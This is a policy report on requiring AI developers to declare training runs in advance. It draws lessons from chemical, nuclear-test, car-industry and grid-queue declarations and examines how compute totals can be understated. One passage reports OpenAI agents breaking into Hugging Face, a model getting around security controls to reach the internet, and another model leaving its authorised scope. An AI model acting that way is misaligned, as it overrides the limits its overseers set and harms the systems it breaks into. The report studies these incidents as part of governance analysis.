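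Smaller amounts trigger a declaration when the chemical is more dangerous. The treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists sets three levels for Schedule 2: one kilogram for the most dangerous chemicals, 100 kilograms for others in part A, and one tonne for those in part B. The Schedule 3 level is 30 tonnes, according to acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Governments report Schedule 3 production only in broad ranges, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

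Under the chemical convention, a government can add an activity to its annual declaration up to five days before the activity starts. Companies have to tell their own government sooner. American regulations issued around 2000 required them to submit the annual plan by 3 September and any additions 15 days ahead, which gave officials ten days to pass an addition on. Because a company can decide in June to start an activity in July, the annual declaration is only a forecast. The naval treaty of 1936 was stricter, and made a government wait four more months after it changed a design.

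The five-day rule applies to extra activity, so a company that planned to make a chemical and then didn't has no duty to cancel, although the past year's figures, which governments must send within 90 days of the year's end, will show the difference. This gives a cautious company a reason to list everything it might make. Listing too much may attract an avoidable inspection, but a company that lists too little has to file again at short notice or break the law. Companies therefore probably over-declare, but people outside the OPCW don't know by how much because governments usually mark their declarations about individual plants as confidential.

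Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 site. They compare the plant's records and equipment with what the government declared, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can't inspect a plan, but they can find out a year later whether the plant did something very different. Declarations often arrive late, even for past activity. Of the 88 states that declared plants or activities for 2023, 68 (77%) did so on time (OPCW, 2025).

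To cover undeclared sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and a government with good evidence may not want to reveal how it got that evidence. The routine inspections therefore provide a good deal of information about declared plants but little about hidden ones.

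The convention uses two thresholds, which makes it harder for a plant to stay off the OPCW's list by lying. A Schedule 2 plant must declare at a tenth of the amount at which the OPCW may inspect it, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance for companies. Suppose a plant intends to make 12 tonnes of a part B chemical, which has a declaration threshold of 1 tonne and an inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. Its managers could avoid routine inspection by declaring 9 tonnes, but the plant would still be on the list, and they would have to repeat the false figure after the year ended. To stay off the list, they would have to hide more than 11 tonnes. With a single threshold at 10 tonnes, hiding about 2 tonnes would be enough to keep the plant off the list.

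A regulator could treat training runs the same way, requiring a short notice from 10^25 operations and inspecting only from 10^26. A developer who reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 0.9 × 10^26 would escape inspection but would still have filed a false number.

### Nuclear tests that a rival could measure

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither side ratified it for years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests well enough from abroad. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The success of these experiments led both countries to ratify the treaty in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American research group.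 A new protocol, signed in June 1990, set out what each side had to declare and what the other could do in response.

By 1 June each year, each country had to say how many tests it expected to carry out in the next calendar year with planned yields above 35 kilotons, and how many above 50. At least 200 days before any test that the other side had a right to verify, it had to supply the details. The rights depended on the planned yield:

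| Planned yield | What the other side could do |
|---|---|
| Up to 35 kilotons | Normally nothing beyond distant monitoring |
| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the test site and take rock samples |
| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the shock wave underground and use seismic stations inside the testing country |

To measure the yield underground, technicians lowered a cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave at a given distance, so the technicians could calculate the yield from this speed. American officials claimed an accuracy of about 30%, against a factor of two for the seismic methods they had used from abroad. The 200 days left time to drill the hole, study the rock and ship the equipment. This is the only one of the five schemes whose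 lead time clearly follows from what a verifier had to prepare.

Because rights depended on the declared yield, a country could have tried to avoid visitors by declaring low. Suppose it planned 140 kilotons and declared 34. Seismologists estimated yields at the main Soviet test site with a formula close to this one:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The declared test should produce a magnitude of 5.60, and the real one would produce 6.06. The real yield would be about four times the declared yield, well outside a factor of two, so foreign stations would detect the difference. A country that declared 34 kilotons and exploded 55 would probably go undetected, but it would gain little, since 55 is far below the limit of 150.

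In the early years, if a country declared no tests above 50 kilotons, the protocol still let the other side make underground measurements at up to two of the country's largest tests each year, so low declarations could reduce the number of visits but not end them.

Designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two governments had agreed in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. Without such an allowance, an honest country would have had to plan its tests well below the limit or risk an accusation of cheating whenever a bomb worked better than expected. A training declaration that forecasts capability would need a similar allowance.

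The protocol was used only briefly. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, before the protocol took effect, and the United States carried out its last in September 1992. Soviet specialists measured an American test in Nevada in September 1991, but no Soviet declaration of a large test ever went through the full procedure. The case shows that two hostile governments could agree to base access to a secret site on a declared number, but it provides almost no evidence of how honest their declarations would have been over many years.

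### Car makers that published their plans

For decades the large American car makers told a trade journal, *Ward's Automotive Reports*, how many cars they planned to build, though no law required it. The economists Maura Doyle and Christopher Snyder used these figures for 1965 to 1995 in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1999). A company's first plan for a month could appear up to six months ahead, and revised plans followed as the month approached. The journal then published how many cars the company had built.

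Doyle and Snyder could therefore follow a plan through its revisions to the final output, and compare it with what rivals did in the meantime. They found that an unexpectedly large plan from one company was followed by changes in its rivals' later plans and production, and that the rivals typically revised their plans upward.

The direction matters, because a company might plan more cars for two quite different reasons. Take two identical car makers in a textbook model of competition, in which the price falls as total output rises:

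price = A − total output

Let A be 100 and let each car cost 10 to make, in arbitrary units. Each company does best by building 30 cars. Now suppose the first announces 34.

| Reason for the announcement | First company | Rival's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cost has fallen from 10 to 4 | 34 | 28 |
| Demand has risen, so A is 112 | 34 | 34 |

The rival should plan to make fewer cars if the first company has become more efficient, but more if buyers want more cars. The upward revisions in the data fit the demand explanation, and Doyle and Snyder read them as evidence that the companies were sharing information about demand.

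Rivals must have learned something from the figures, since sensible managers would have ignored pure bluff. But a plan can be informative and still inaccurate. If a company's plans were always 10% too high, readers could easily correct for the error after a few years. The car makers' audience had three decades of monthly plans to compare with monthly output, whereas a regulator might see only two large training runs a year from one company.

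The result also suggests that openness may not calm a race. Car companies seem to have built more when they learned that a competitor planned to build more. An AI developer might likewise respond to a rival's large training run with a larger run of its own if it took the rival's run as a sign that larger models would be profitable. It might instead give up, as in the first row of the table, if it thought that the rival had cheaper chips.

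### Power plants and data centres that were never built

A developer that wants to connect a wind farm or a data centre to the power grid must first file a request, so that engineers can study whether the lines can handle the extra power. In it, the developer declares where the project will be, how large it is and when it should start. American grid operators have received thousands of these advance declarations, and most of the projects were never built.

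Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks requests to connect power plants and batteries to the US grid in a yearly report called *Queued Up*. The 2024 edition found that developers had asked to connect nearly 2,600 gigawatts by the end of 2023, about twice the combined capacity of all US power plants then operating. Of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018, 19% were running by the end of 2023. They made up 14% of the capacity requested, so larger projects were less likely to succeed.

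It was reasonable for these developers to file several connection requests, see what each would cost and keep the cheapest, and few of them were lying in any ordinary sense. A developer learns the cost of a connection only after engineers have studied the request, and an early place in the queue used to be valuable. Each time a developer withdrew a request, the engineers had to redo their studies for the projects behind it, which slowed the queue and made an early place more valuable.

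Requests for data centre power have also overstated real demand, because companies ask about several sites for one project and then use less power than they requested. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt campus and asks about five sites, each served by a different utility. Together, the utilities expect 2,500 megawatts of demand. If the company builds one campus and uses half the power it requested, the real demand is 250 megawatts, a tenth of the total. In 2025 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecast demand from new data centres at about half of what they had requested, because earlier ones had drawn only about half. Late that year, requests from large users in its area exceeded 200 gigawatts, though the highest demand it had ever met was 85.5 gigawatts.

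Regulators have responded by making a request more expensive and harder to file without a real project. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees transmission between states, issued Order 2023 for power plants. A developer must now show control of 90% of the land when it applies, for example through a lease. For a 200-megawatt plant it also pays a $250,000 deposit for studies and another $500,000 to show that it is serious. The deposits then grow with the plant's share of the cost of strengthening the grid. If that share is $20 million, the developer must put down:

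- 5%, or $1 million, after the first study
- 10%, or $2 million, before the detailed study
- 20%, or $4 million, when it signs a connection agreement

A developer that withdraws late and raises others' costs can lose money on the same scale. The rising scale suits honest developers because they can withdraw cheaply before they know the cost of connecting, and they pay more only if they withdraw after learning it.

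Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, which covers new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove that they control the site, and make a financial commitment whose details the state's utility commission sets. They must also disclose any substantially similar request that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. This disclosure lets utilities count duplicate requests as one, so a company can keep five options open without misleading them.

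The study fee alone would deter few companies. For a 500-megawatt campus, $100,000 is $200 a megawatt, and a company could file four duplicate requests for $400,000. The financial commitment could matter much more, depending on whether the company gets it back. Suppose each request needs a deposit of $50,000 a megawatt, or $25 million. If the deposit is refunded when the company withdraws, and its cost of capital is 5% a year, four duplicates cost $5 million a year. If the deposit is forfeited, they cost $100 million. This is the distinction between refundable and forfeited deposits in the theory of costly signals, applied to a company that wants to keep its options open rather than bluff.

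Ohio has the clearest before-and-after figures. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved special terms for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, a large data centre must pay for at least 85% of the power it says it needs, even if it uses less. When AEP Ohio then asked developers to confirm their requests on these terms, the total fell by more than half, from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the missing 17 gigawatts may still have been real demand, because serious developers would also have dropped out if they weren't ready to sign for 12 years or could find easier terms in another state.

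The evidence from Texas is less clear. Requests kept rising through 2025, but the commission was still writing the detailed rules after the law passed, so the increase doesn't show that the law failed. A Texas utility also can't easily check whether a developer has filed the same project in Ohio without disclosing it. Unless utilities pool their lists, they have to trust developers to disclose duplicates.

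### What separates the good records from the bad

The cases differ in whether outsiders could observe the declared quantity, what burden the declaration placed on the declarer, and what happened to the record when plans changed.

| | Could outsiders observe the quantity? | What did declaring cost? | Were amendments recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army exercises | Fairly well with observers present, poorly without them | Little, until the numbers brought observers | Yes, for exercises on the calendar |
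| Chemical production | Afterwards, through plant records and inspections | Paperwork and a possible inspection | Additions were; dropped plans showed only in the next year's figures |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, with instruments | Foreign specialists at a secret site | A yearly count, then a notice for each test |
| Car production | Yes, in published output | Almost nothing in money, but rivals could read the plan | Yes, every revised plan appeared in print |
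| Grid connections | Yes, but often years later | Once very little, now land and large deposits | Withdrawals were, usually without the reason |

Whether declarers told the truth about size seems to have depended most on whether outsiders could observe it. The car makers paid nothing to declare their plans and faced no penalty, yet rivals took the plans seriously, and everybody could see the output a few months later. In a 2017 military exercise, estimates of the size were close to the declared figure in Belarus but far above it in Russia. Navies in the 1930s were likewise more reliable about the number of their ships than about the ships' weight.

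Some declarers had reason to declare too much, and others too little. When filing a plan cost almost nothing and secured something valuable, such as a place in a queue, declarers filed far too many. When a larger number brought unwelcome visitors, as under the Vienna Document, the declared numbers stayed small. A deposit would make this second problem worse by giving a government or company another reason to declare less. Regulators therefore need to know whether a declarer is tempted to overstate or understate its plans before they decide what to charge, and Zapad 2025 suggests that the temptation can reverse within a few years.

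Amendments helped mainly where the old version was kept alongside the new one. Doyle and Snyder could study 30 years of car plans because the journal had printed each revision, so a reader could see whether a company regularly announced high figures and cut them later. Grid records show that a project withdrew, but they seldom show whether the developer lost its financing, found a better site or never meant to build. A reader who sees only the final entry can't tell an honest change of plan from an abandoned bluff.

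## How far ahead can an AI company say what it will train?

Once an AI company has settled a model's design and reserved the chips, it can probably say to within a few weeks when a training run will start. A year ahead, it can give little more than a rough count of runs and their likely sizes. The evidence is thin because companies rarely publish start dates, but several changes of plan in 2026 show that even a near date can easily change.

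### Anthropic's next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). He added that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

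Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks.

Amodei's statement is vague about the length of the delay. Anthropic could have moved the start from 20 November to 1 January, a delay of six weeks, or from 1 November to 31 January, a delay of 13 weeks.

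NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in pretraining a new frontier model. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, the company said it had put off the pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. This was apparently the same delay that Amodei described in his essay, where he also gave alignment as a reason.

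Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date beforehand and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but a weaker reason to believe Anthropic's explanation for it. A company whose cluster was late would also have to postpone its run, and might prefer to call the delay a safety measure. There is no sign that this happened at Anthropic, but an outsider couldn't rule it out.

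| Anthropic's claim | Evidence available to outsiders | What they couldn't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| It had planned to start in November | No public statement of the date before November | The exact day, and how firm the plan was |
| It postponed the run | The October prospectus | The length of the delay |
| It did so for security and alignment | Its own account of staff moves and new clusters | Whether the run would have been late anyway |
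| Smaller research continued | A footnote in Amodei's essay | How much research, and how much time it saves |
| It will start in January at the earliest | None yet | Whether it keeps to this |

The footnote matters because developers use small experiments to settle the design of a large run. Amodei wrote that continuing them would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If the experiments recovered two of the six weeks, the finished model would be only four weeks late. Outsiders can't estimate the true figure, and a declaration limited to large runs wouldn't reveal it.

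Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It must pay much of this "regardless of actual usage", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These contracts are good evidence that Anthropic will have the capacity for a large training run, but weak evidence of when it will start one, since it can use the same chips to serve customers in the meantime. Plans for data centres are also uncertain, as the gap between requested and actual power use in Texas showed.

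A few outsiders may have been better placed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that included the prospectus filing. But its reported findings were about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and thezvi complains that AI companies haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised.

Announcing the delay didn't obviously hurt the company, whose shares rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches notes that a large share index was adding the stock at the close, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise can't be credited to the essay alone. A six-week pause in pretraining would still hurt the company if rivals used it to catch up, but outsiders can't infer that harm from the share price.

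### Training a model and releasing it

Amodei also disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. Some news reports led with this pause, including Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, while the Associated Press wrote about training. Both were right, but someone who read only one headline could easily have misunderstood what had stopped. Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout.

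A company can change its release plans without changing anything about training. In June 2024, Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". By November, its CEO, Dario Amodei, would say only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The promised date then disappeared from Anthropic's website.

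Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two conflicting outside accounts of what had happened. Bloomberg reported that leading developers, including Anthropic, were disappointed with recent large runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training the model successfully and was using it internally to improve a smaller, cheaper one. If SemiAnalysis was right, a declaration of the training run would have been accurate even though the public never got the model.

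Anthropic has since withheld other finished models. Nolan's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) reports that the company judged Claude Mythos too risky to release to the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed another trained model that it had no plans to release externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Product launches are therefore an incomplete record of a company's training runs.

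OpenAI has changed its plans for both training and release. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet, according to Lotz. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

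| Model or run | Change of plan | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Missed its promised release in 2024 | Release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly late in February 2025, after almost a week of extra tests | Release |
| Claude Mythos | Withheld from the public in April 2026 | Release |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August 2026 | Training |
| OpenAI's most powerful models | Delayed in September 2026 | Training |
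| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 release shelved | Release |
| Anthropic's next model | Moved from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Training |

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes a short delay to the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's safety team feared that the model could help someone make biological weapons, and it needed the extra days to conclude that the model was not that capable. Even this short delay would have made a declaration with an exact release date wrong.

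We can't tell from these cases how often training plans slip, because companies choose which changes to publicise and runs that start on time don't make the news. The three delays to training all date from the second half of 2026, which might mean that plans have become less stable or only that companies have begun to talk about delays.

The planned size of a run can change, as well as its date. OpenAI intended a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4, but it improved less than the company hoped, according to a report in The Information cited by Understanding AI. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. An honest declaration that GPT-4.5's successor would be even larger could therefore have turned out wrong.

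### How much does a missed date prove?

One missed start date is weak evidence that a company was bluffing, because honest companies miss dates too. Suppose officials think that 10% of companies declaring a run are bluffing. Suppose also that honest companies miss the declared start date 40% of the time and bluffers miss it 90% of the time, with the rest deciding to go ahead after all and starting on time. One miss then raises the probability that a company is bluffing from 10% to 20%.

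Out of 1,000 declarations, 100 would be bluffs and 90 of those would miss their date. The other 900 would be honest, and 360 of those would miss too. The chance that a company which missed its date was bluffing is:

90 ÷ (90 + 360) = 20%

The officials are twice as suspicious after the miss, but four out of five companies in this position are honest. If officials treated every miss as a lie, most of the companies they accused would be honest.

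Repeated misses are more informative. If each one is independent, suspicion rises as follows:

| Dates missed in a row | Chance that the company is bluffing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 74% |

A company that does two large runs a year would need two years to record four misses. Those misses may not be independent, since a late shipment of chips could delay several runs at once.

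Officials learn more when a company starts a run on time. Honest companies do so 60% of the time and bluffers 10%, so one on-time start lowers the estimated chance that a company is bluffing from 10% to about 2%. An honest company therefore gains a lot from a single accurate declaration, provided that somebody can confirm when the run started.

A missed date is also stronger evidence of bluffing when the notice is shorter. If honest companies missed only 10% of dates declared a month ahead, and bluffers still missed 90%, one miss would raise the estimated chance that a company is bluffing from 10% to 50%. A date declared a year ahead gives the recipient more notice but is much less useful for judging honesty.

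Officials could build a record of a company's forecasts faster by also asking for dates for the steps before a run. A company might forecast when its cluster will be ready, when it will finish its small experiments, and when it will settle the training data. Together with the forecast for the run itself, that makes four per run. At two runs a year, officials could check eight forecasts a year instead of two.

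The forecasts have to be specific. "Later this year" sets a deadline, unlike "at some point", but a company could go further and give an 80% chance that a run above 10^26 operations will start by 31 March. If only three of ten such forecasts came true, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. The chance of three or fewer successes is less than one in 1,000 if the forecasts are independent and the 80% figure is accurate. The company might be overconfident rather than dishonest, but officials could discount its dates in either case.

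Penalties for missed dates would make such a record unreliable, because companies would declare later dates than they expected. It would be better to publish the score, or share it with the recipient, and penalize only false statements about what the company intended when it filed.

### Yearly, quarterly or before each run

A large run lasts two to four months, so between yearly declarations a company can start and finish one and change its products several times. Anthropic released at least four models between 22 September and 9 November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. A company under that pressure won't keep to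 a year-old plan if it finds a better one.

Releases come more often than large pretraining runs because a developer can produce several models from the same base or improve an old one with more reinforcement learning. A yearly outline could therefore cover the main pretraining runs fairly well and still miss most of the products. Overlapping reinforcement learning runs are harder to put on a calendar, so a total for each quarter may be more realistic than a start date for every run.

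| | Yearly | Quarterly | Before each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait to hear of a run decided just after a filing | 12 months | 3 months | None |
| 90-day runs that fit into that gap | Four | One | None |
| Filings a year for a company with two runs | One | Four | Two |
| Accuracy of start dates | Poor | Fair for the next few months | Good |
| What the recipient doesn't see | Later decisions | Runs decided and started between filings | The company's longer-term plans |

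A quarterly timetable could have left officials who relied on the notices with the wrong date for Anthropic's run for more than 11 weeks after the delay became public. Suppose the US quarterly rule had been in force and Anthropic had decided between 15 and 26 October to postpone the run. The 15 October notice would have given the November plan, and the next notice wouldn't have been due until 15 January.

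Notice before each run avoids this problem but gives no overview. An official who has received no notices can't tell whether a company plans no runs that year or three starting next month. It makes sense to combine this notice with a yearly outline, as the naval treaty of 1936 did.

### A two-stage schedule

In a two-stage schedule, each company would file an outline every December and a detailed notice at least 30 days before each large run. The outline would give the likely quarter, a range for training compute, the possible sites and the chance that the run goes ahead. Companies shouldn't have to include expected capability. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models, so a forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet would be mostly guesswork.

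Here is how the schedule would apply to an invented company with the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example:

| Date | Step | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Yearly outline | One new base model, 2–4 × 10^26 FLOP, start between April and June, 80% likely |
| 15 March 2027 | Detailed notice | Start on 14 April, 90 days, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, one named cluster |
| 3 April | Amendment | Run extended to 116 days and 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
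| 3 May | New earliest start | Confirmation that training has begun |
| 27 August | End of training | Date of completion |
| By 26 September | Final report | Actual dates, compute and clusters, with reasons for any differences |

The amendment restarts the 30-day wait, because otherwise the company could declare a small run and enlarge it just before it starts. Not every change should restart the wait. A sensible rule might do so if planned compute rises by more than 25% or if the company changes the run's site or purpose. If the company shrinks the run, it would only need to correct the declaration.

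Postponing a run should not restart the waiting period either. A company that finds a security problem should be free to delay without having to wait another month, and restarting the wait would discourage delays like Anthropic's. The company would only have to file the new date. If the run still hadn't started 90 days after the original date, the notice would lapse. Without that limit, a company could keep a notice open for a run it might never want, much as energy developers kept places in the queue for a grid connection.

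Thirty days' notice is a compromise. Officials need time to compare the notice with the outline, ask questions and read the answers, but evaluators can do much of their preparation while the model trains. The naval treaty's four months would force a company to fix its design before it had finished its small experiments. Erben and colleagues infer that plans are fairly firm only in the last weeks before training, so a much longer notice period would also lead to many more amendments.

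With this schedule, someone outside Anthropic would have known the November date before it passed. Anthropic would have sent the detailed notice in October at the latest, and a correction when it changed its mind. In January, the recipient could have calculated the exact delay from the confirmation that the run had started. These would still be Anthropic's own statements, but it would have made them before it knew how events would turn out, leaving it less room to adjust the story afterwards.

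The yearly outline would be less accurate. Moving a run from November to January shifts it into another year, so even an outline that gave only the quarter would have been wrong. The outline's main use is to make omissions awkward, because if a company files a detailed notice for a run it never listed, officials can ask when it decided on the run. Companies might respond by listing every run they could imagine, but after a few years officials could compare the stated chances with what happened and see, for example, that a company had carried out only two of the ten runs it called 80% likely.

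The schedule causes no delay if a company files while it is still preparing and then keeps to its plan, but changing the plan costs money. In the example, the amendment moves the earliest start from 14 April to 3 May. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for those 19 days would cost about $91 million.

The average cost would be lower. If 40% of notices need an amendment that restarts the 30-day wait, and the amendments arrive on average halfway through it, the expected delay is six days per run. The idle chip time would cost about $29 million, or 7% of the $432 million that a 90-day run costs at the same price.

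The delay may matter more than the money. An amendment on the last day of the wait would delay training by another 30 days, more than two-thirds of the six weeks that Amodei considers substantial. A company could avoid this by settling its design earlier, but it might then train a worse model. If only some developers had to file, they would lose time relative to rivals that didn't, so the delay would be easier to accept if every developer near the frontier followed the same schedule.

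## Which parts of a training-run declaration are easy to misstate?

Purpose and expected capability are the easiest entries to misstate, because one describes an intention and the other a forecast. Location is the hardest, because a building full of machines is hard to hide. Two honest engineers could report compute totals for the same model that differ by a factor of two, even though compute looks like the most exact entry.

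*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares existing rules and finds that they all rely on companies' own compute figures. The declared figure therefore depends heavily on what the rule tells companies to count.

### What goes into the total

Take a developer that plans to spend 0.8 × 10^26 operations on pretraining and 0.5 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning. It will spend another 0.3 × 10^26 on synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model writes. If the threshold is 10^26, the counting rule decides whether the company has to declare the model at all:

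| What the rule counts | Sum (× 10^26) | Total (× 10^26) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Only operations that directly adjust the parameters | 0.8 + 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Pretraining and all reinforcement learning | 0.8 + 0.5 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 | 1.6 | Yes |

The second row assumes that four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute is used to generate attempts at tasks and a fifth to adjust the model afterwards. If a law mentioned only "training compute", a company could report the figure from any of the four rows in good faith. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI described the third row's method as standard. The compute used for synthetic data in the example is on the high side, at 37.5% of pretraining compute. The article gives a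 share of about 25% for Microsoft's phi-4, which it describes as a relatively extreme case.

The total of 1.6 follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which companies should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that they later discard, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If the company in the example kept one sample in ten and counted only those, it would report 0.03 for synthetic data instead of 0.3.

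The Commission leaves out synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. The company could lower its total to 1.3 by publishing its synthetic data, though its rivals could then use it. The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects to omissions of this kind because a model's final abilities depend heavily on how good the grading is.

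In 2025 Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles for counting compute and development costs. They wanted rules that leave little room for gaming, don't discourage companies from reducing risks, and work consistently across companies and countries. The second aim is a good reason to leave safety tests out of the count, as the Commission does, because a company close to the threshold could otherwise stay below it by testing less.

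Casper and colleagues knew of only one other public set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum's members would generally benefit from lower totals, but its *Issue Brief* recommends the same rules as the Commission on several points.

### Teachers, older models and failures

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The developer has to train the teacher, run it to produce material for the student, and train the student. Epoch AI points out that rules typically count only the student's training. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

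The Commission explicitly leaves out the teacher's training. Otherwise, one large teacher could put dozens of small students above the threshold. The omission does little harm if the developer had to declare the teacher's own run, but it matters if the developer did not, for instance because it never meant to sell the teacher. Requiring the developer to name the teacher in the student's declaration could close this gap.

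Asking developers to declare a teacher model and its compute works less well when the model belongs to another company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A company that copied a rival's model without permission would be unlikely to declare it, and even an honest company wouldn't know how much compute the rival had used.

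Developers also build on older models. The Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model, so the compute adds up. A company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as a new provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It could add 30% and get a noticeably stronger model without normally counting as a new provider. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats fine-tuning, model reuse and model expansion as separate loopholes. A declaration could deal with all three by including two figures, the compute inherited from earlier models and the compute the company will add.

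Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out failed work that is discarded. This is reasonable for judging a finished model, since a discarded version contributes only what the staff learned from it, but it would be a poor rule for declaring plans. A run planned at 3 × 10^26 operations that fails halfway has still occupied 100,000 chips for about six weeks, and nobody knew at the outset that it would fail. The duty to declare should therefore depend on the planned size, and the company should report any failure afterwards.

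### Number formats and margins of error

Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so an engineer who estimates an 8-bit run from the 16-bit speed would get about 0.8 × 10^26 operations when the true total is 1.6 × 10^26. This is an easy mistake to make innocently, but a company could get the same result on purpose if the rule let it count each 8-bit operation as half an operation. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever the format. A declaration should state the format and the peak speed used, so that a reader can repeat the calculation.

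Honest companies can overcount too. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If they recalculate all of them, the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A company that estimated its pretraining from chip activity would then report 1.07 × 10^26 operations instead of 0.8 × 10^26, which would put its reported total over the threshold. Both sets of guidelines exclude these repeated calculations from the count.

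The Commission lets a company estimate training compute by any method, as long as the company believes the reported figure is accurate to within 30%. The company must document its assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits. The margin is generous because companies have to make the estimate before training ends. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, but that allowance covers simplifications in the calculation, not uncertainty about how the run will go.

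With a 30% margin and a threshold of 10^26, a company could report 0.95 × 10^26 for a run that turns out to be 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission asks for the company's best judgement, so deliberately understating the figure would break the rule, but officials would struggle to prove it. The Commission partly addresses this by telling companies below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute. A simpler remedy would be to require notice whenever the top of the margin reaches the threshold. Companies would then have to file once their estimate reached about 0.77 × 10^26.

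### One run or four?

Now suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and enters it as four runs of 0.75 × 10^26. Each is below the threshold, so under a rule that looks at runs one by one, the company has nothing to declare. Whether this is deceptive depends on how the four are related:

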